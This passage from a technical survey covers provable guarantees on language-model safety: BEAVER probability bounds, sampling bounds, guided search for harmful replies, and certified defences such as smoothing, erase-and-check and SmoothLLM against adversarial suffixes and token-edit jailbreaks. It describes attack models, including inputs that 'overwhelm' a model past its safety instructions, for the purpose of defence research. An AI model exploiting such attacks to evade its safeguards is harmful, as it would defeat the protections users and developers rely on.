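The theorem therefore guarantees no particular refusal rate. The experiments are better evidence for the method. On 520 harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues hadn't used to find the circuit, refusal stayed above 95% in all three model families. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% with the penalty and 61.2% without it. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so anyone repeating the tests will have to settle which to use. A developer who uses this method could report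 the measured refusal rate with the prompts and settings, but could not claim a proven minimum.

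## Guarantees on refusal that do not use norms

A developer can still prove narrower guarantees about refusal without using norms. The methods below hold the prompt fixed, allow only a few edits to its tokens, or work only on a tiny model. None of them covers changes to the weights, so the developer has to rerun them after fine-tuning or quantising the model.

### Exploring the possible replies

A model has far too many possible replies to check them all, but it often puts most of its probability on relatively few of them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to bound P, the probability that the reply to one fixed prompt passes a check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads only the finished reply.

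The BEAVER algorithm stores the openings of replies in a prefix tree, where each node extends its parent by one token. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1. At this point P could be anywhere from 0 to 1.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved node.
3. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once and add a child node for each possible next token. The children's probabilities add up to the parent's, so the limits on P stay the same.
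4. If the reply is finished, run the check. A pass adds the reply's probability to the lower limit, and a fail subtracts it from the upper limit.
5. Stop when every unresolved node has probability at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance, or when the computing budget runs out.

The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the unresolved nodes. Both limits hold after every step, so stopping early gives a wider interval that is still valid.

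Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. A reply fails if it contains a dangerous command such as "rm", which deletes files. The first run gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, with the rest spread over less likely openings. Two finished replies that start with "ls" pass, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.18, which raises the lower limit to 0.48. A harmless "echo" command raises it to 0.58. A finished "rm" command with probability 0.09 then lowers the upper limit to 0.91. With ε = 0.08, the search stops there, after eight runs of the model.

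If later tokens can't undo a failure, the algorithm can check unfinished replies too. In the example, it could reject "rm" and another forbidden command, "chmod", as soon as they appear. This would save three runs and reduce the upper limit to 0.83.

No other search order reaches the tolerance in fewer runs if each run expands one node. A reply's opening is at least as probable as any continuation of it, so every method has to expand all unfinished openings with probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. To save memory, it keeps at most the 500 most likely next tokens at each node and counts the rest as unresolved.

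### Interval widths

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to elicit a bad reply. In the privacy task, a reply failed if it contained a real email address from a leaked set. In the toxicity task, a reply failed if an automated classifier rated it or any prefix of it as toxic. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of passing.

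| Model | Privacy | Width | Toxicity | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.513 to 0.517 | 0.004 | 0.684 to 0.908 | 0.224 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.527 to 0.536 | 0.009 | 0.031 to 0.317 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.470 to 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.004 to 0.394 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.466 to 0.486 | 0.020 | 0.566 to 0.786 | 0.220 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.510 to 0.523 | 0.013 | 0.022 to 0.237 | 0.215 |

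The third task was to complete code without adding a known kind of security flaw. The average width was about 0.25 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.22 for Gemma-3-12B on the first 50 prompts.

The privacy intervals are narrow because the replies are short and a few addresses hold most of the probability. Toxicity replies could run to 32 tokens and had many more plausible wordings. Reducing the tolerance ε narrows the intervals only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.27 to 0.18 but raised the average number of runs per prompt from 82 to 4,068.

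These intervals apply to sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Many deployed models sample more narrowly, which concentrates the probability on fewer replies. One such setup samples Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 from at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and often excludes the least likely of those too. This reduced the average gap on toxicity to 0.036 and raised the number of prompts with a proven pass probability of at least 0.9 from 144 to 234 out of 300. That guarantee holds only for those sampling settings.

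### Why refusals are hard to certify this way

Models can word a refusal in many ways, and each wording may be too unlikely for the search to reach. Suppose a model always refuses, its replies are longer than ten tokens, and it has two equally likely choices for each token. After ten tokens, there are 1,024 possible openings, each with a probability just below 0.001. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would stop after 1,023 runs without finishing a reply. Its limits on the refusal probability would still be 0 and 1, although the model refuses every time.

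Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar result for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled reasoning texts for toxic requests and bounded the probability that the answer would pass the toxicity check. In the 404 cases where the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, BEAVER proved that this probability was at least 0.9 in only 46 and below 0.9 in 15. The other 343 were undecided.

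P_R avoids this problem because a single run gives its exact value, but it covers only the first token. The 32-token limit leaves a similar gap, since a reply that refuses for 32 tokens and then complies would count as a refusal.

The method requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but usually not on commercial services. Its verdicts can also change between runs, because the software computes slightly different probabilities each time. Two runs with identical settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

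### Sampling replies

Sampling needs no access to the model's internals and works for replies of any length. Let q be the probability that a reply to a given prompt fails the check. If we draw n independent replies, the probability that none of them fails is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A large q makes a clean sample unlikely. The 95% upper limit u is the value of q at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%:

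(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,000, this gives u = 0.0030. For large n, u is close to 3/n, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million replies with no failures.

If k replies fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of q at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. One failure in 1,000 replies raises the limit to 0.47%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction and gives a limit of 0.37% for 1,000 replies with no failures.

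The 95% is how often the procedure gives a true limit. If we test 100 prompts this way, about five of the limits could be false. To be 95% confident in all 100 limits at once, we can replace 0.05 with 0.0005 in the formula, which raises each limit to 0.76%. We also have to choose n in advance, because the stated confidence doesn't hold if we keep sampling until the result looks good.

The same formula can bound the average failure rate over a population of prompts. If we draw 1,000 prompts at random from the population, sample one reply to each and see no failures, that rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, although an individual prompt could still fail every time.

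### Searching for rare harmful replies

When no sampled reply is harmful, sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues raise this bound by searching the tree of possible replies for harmful branches.

They first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model. From these they compute a harmful direction at each layer, the way Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. The search then favours openings that are probable and whose hidden states point in the harmful direction. Whenever the check classifies an opening as harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to the lower limit and stops exploring that branch.

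The harmful direction only guides the search. If it is wrong, the search may find nothing, but the lower bound still holds because it is the sum of the probabilities of separate harmful replies. This requires that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues.

They tested four requests with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. The table gives the results at temperature 1, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step.

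| Model and request | Lower limit from search | Lower limit from sampling | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, first request | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second request | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, third request | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fourth request | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.102 |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for at most a few dozen replies. For the second request, the true probability could be anywhere between 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052, a range of five orders of magnitude.

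A lower limit on harm can disprove a safety claim but can't establish one, and the disproof depends on how accurately the check identifies harmful replies. In three of the four tests, the check was a list of three forbidden terms, so a reply that only mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, it proved that the probability of passing was below 0.9 for 20 of them, while BEAVER proved this for 47.

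### Allowing a few token edits

A guarantee can cover more than one prompt if it holds for any change an attacker makes to a limited number of tokens. One approach is to hide most of the prompt at random, run a harmfulness classifier on what remains, and take a majority vote over many random selections of hidden tokens.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give a simple proof of why this works. Suppose the prompt has N tokens, the attacker changes r of them, and the classifier sees k tokens chosen at random. The probability that it sees none of the changed tokens is

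ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. In those cases, the classifier's input is the same as before the attack, so its verdict is too. If it calls the original prompt harmful with probability p, the attack can lower that probability by at most 1 − ρ. The majority verdict therefore stays the same if

p − (1 − ρ) > ½

If the classifier sees four random tokens of a 20-token prompt, ρ is 0.80 for one edit and p must be above 0.70. For two edits, ρ is 0.63 and p must be above 0.87, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful request from a random fifth of its tokens more than 87% of the time. Three edits cannot be certified, because p would have to be above 1.

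The condition in Cheng and colleagues' theorem is weaker than their proof requires. The proof requires the margin 2p − 1 to be more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ. If the classifier sees 70% of the tokens, a single trigger word appears in 70% of the votes and could reverse the majority even when p = 1. The theorem's condition would still certify the prompt against that edit.

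In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use randomised smoothing to certify detectors of harmful prompts. They apply several kinds of random noise to the prompt, including replacing tokens with random ones. They then consider every detector that flags noisy copies of the original prompt at the same rate as the real detector, and find the lowest rate at which any of them could flag noisy copies of an edited version. The worst-case detector first flags the texts that are most likely to come from the original prompt relative to the edited one, and continues down this ranking until it reaches the known rate on the original.

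The certificate covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt for a detector based on GPT-4o. It covered an average of 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B, but only when the attacker was limited to changing a padded suffix.

Certified sizes can't grow indefinitely, because enough edits turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. With that suffix added, a correct detector should no longer classify the prompt as harmful.

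These certificates cover the detector's classification, not the model's own refusal. A service that blocks every flagged prompt can rely on the guarantee, but anyone who has an open-weight model can run it without the detector.

### Checking every allowed erasure

Another defence, erase-and-check, checks a complete set of versions of the prompt instead of adding random noise. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes the method as erasing tokens from the prompt and having a safety model check what remains. If an attacker adds at most five tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the versions made by erasing zero to five tokens from the end must be the original. A filter that catches the original therefore also catches the attack, with no statistical error.

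Checking for a suffix of up to five tokens takes six runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert up to five tokens anywhere, checking a prompt that is 30 tokens long after the insertion takes 174,437 runs. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* notes that a longer attack can fall outside the guarantee. More erasures also create more chances for false alarms, because a harmless prompt such as "How do I kill a process?" can look harmful without its last word.

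Some certificates depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. The certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes that an adversarial suffix works with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 90% of the copies change enough characters. Each copy then fails with probability at most 0.145, and a majority of 11 copies fails with probability at most about 0.2%. If an attacker finds a suffix that survives more changes, the assumption is false and the 0.2% bound no longer applies.

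### Proofs over every string

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, prove that a model can be "overwhelmed" by a fixed opening, meaning that its next token is the same whatever text follows, up to a given length, as long as the last token of the input stays fixed. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹³⁴ possible texts of 30 tokens, so no test could check them all.

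The proof limits how much attention the free text can receive. If 400 fixed tokens each have a score of at least 0 and 30 free tokens each have a score of at most 1, the free tokens receive at most 17% of the attention. With only 40 fixed tokens, the limit rises to 67%.

From such limits, the algorithm calculates W, the most that any logit can differ between two free texts. It then runs the model on one such text and measures the top token's logit lead over the runner-up. If W is less than half this lead, no free text can change the greedy choice. The proof still uses Lipschitz bounds for the parts of the model outside attention, but it covers actual strings instead of a ball around one input.

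The experiments used a one-layer transformer of width 512 trained on news articles, with fixed openings of up to 500 tokens. They covered a narrower case than the theorem because the free text had to be a reordering of one given passage, such as a quotation from *Hamlet*. The algorithm proved that some openings overwhelmed the model, including a long repetition of "what is it". The calculated limit on the logit change barely moved while the openings were short, then dropped sharply at around 180 and 350 tokens.

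The guarantee covers only the next token. Stambler and colleagues also had the model generate more tokens and repeated the proof at each step. The proof continued to hold for the *Hamlet* passage after repeated or random openings, but failed after a few tokens in some other cases.

Adding layers would mean multiplying Lipschitz constants, which Stambler and colleagues say would make the bounds too loose to be useful. Even if the proof worked for a chat model, an opening that made the model refuse whatever followed would also make it refuse harmless requests. Stambler and colleagues see overwhelming mainly as a weakness, since a user could write text that makes the model ignore part of its safety instructions.

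### Comparing the methods

| Method | What may vary | Certain or statistical | Largest model shown | Typical width or certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | The reply to one prompt, up to 32 tokens | Certain, up to rounding | Llama-3.3-70B | Average widths of 0.004 to 0.39 |
| Binomial sampling | The reply to one prompt, or randomly drawn prompts | Statistical | Works for any model | 0.003 after 1,000 clean replies |
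| Guided search (Nazeri and colleagues) | The reply to one prompt, up to 128 tokens | Certain, but only a lower limit on harm | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Lower limits of 0 to 10⁻⁶ |
| Randomised smoothing (Chen and colleagues) | A few tokens of the prompt | Statistical, because sampling estimates the vote | Detector based on GPT-4o | 2.02 tokens on average |
| Overwhelming (Stambler and colleagues) | The order of the tokens in one passage | Certain | One layer, width 512 | No change in the next token |

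BEAVER and sampling are the most practical choices for a large chat model. For a short reply with few likely wordings, BEAVER gives a narrow interval without statistical error. For a full-length refusal, 1,000 samples will usually give a much tighter upper limit on the probability of failure than BEAVER will. Unlike both methods, the norm-based bounds for whole responses cover changes to the hidden state, but they become useless within a few hundred tokens even when those changes are tiny.

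### Certificates in model cards

Wadhwa and colleagues propose that model cards include certified rates for a named check and a published distribution of prompts. Anyone with the weights could then recompute the rates. To get such a rate, a developer draws prompts at random, runs BEAVER on each and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the verdicts.

In the toxicity test, BEAVER proved a pass probability of at least 0.9 for 142 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts. A model card could therefore state with 95% confidence that the pass probability is at least 0.9 for at least 41% of the prompt distribution. This would cover replies of up to 32 tokens at temperature 1, as judged by that toxicity classifier. It would not give a minimum refusal rate, because a harmless continuation also passes.
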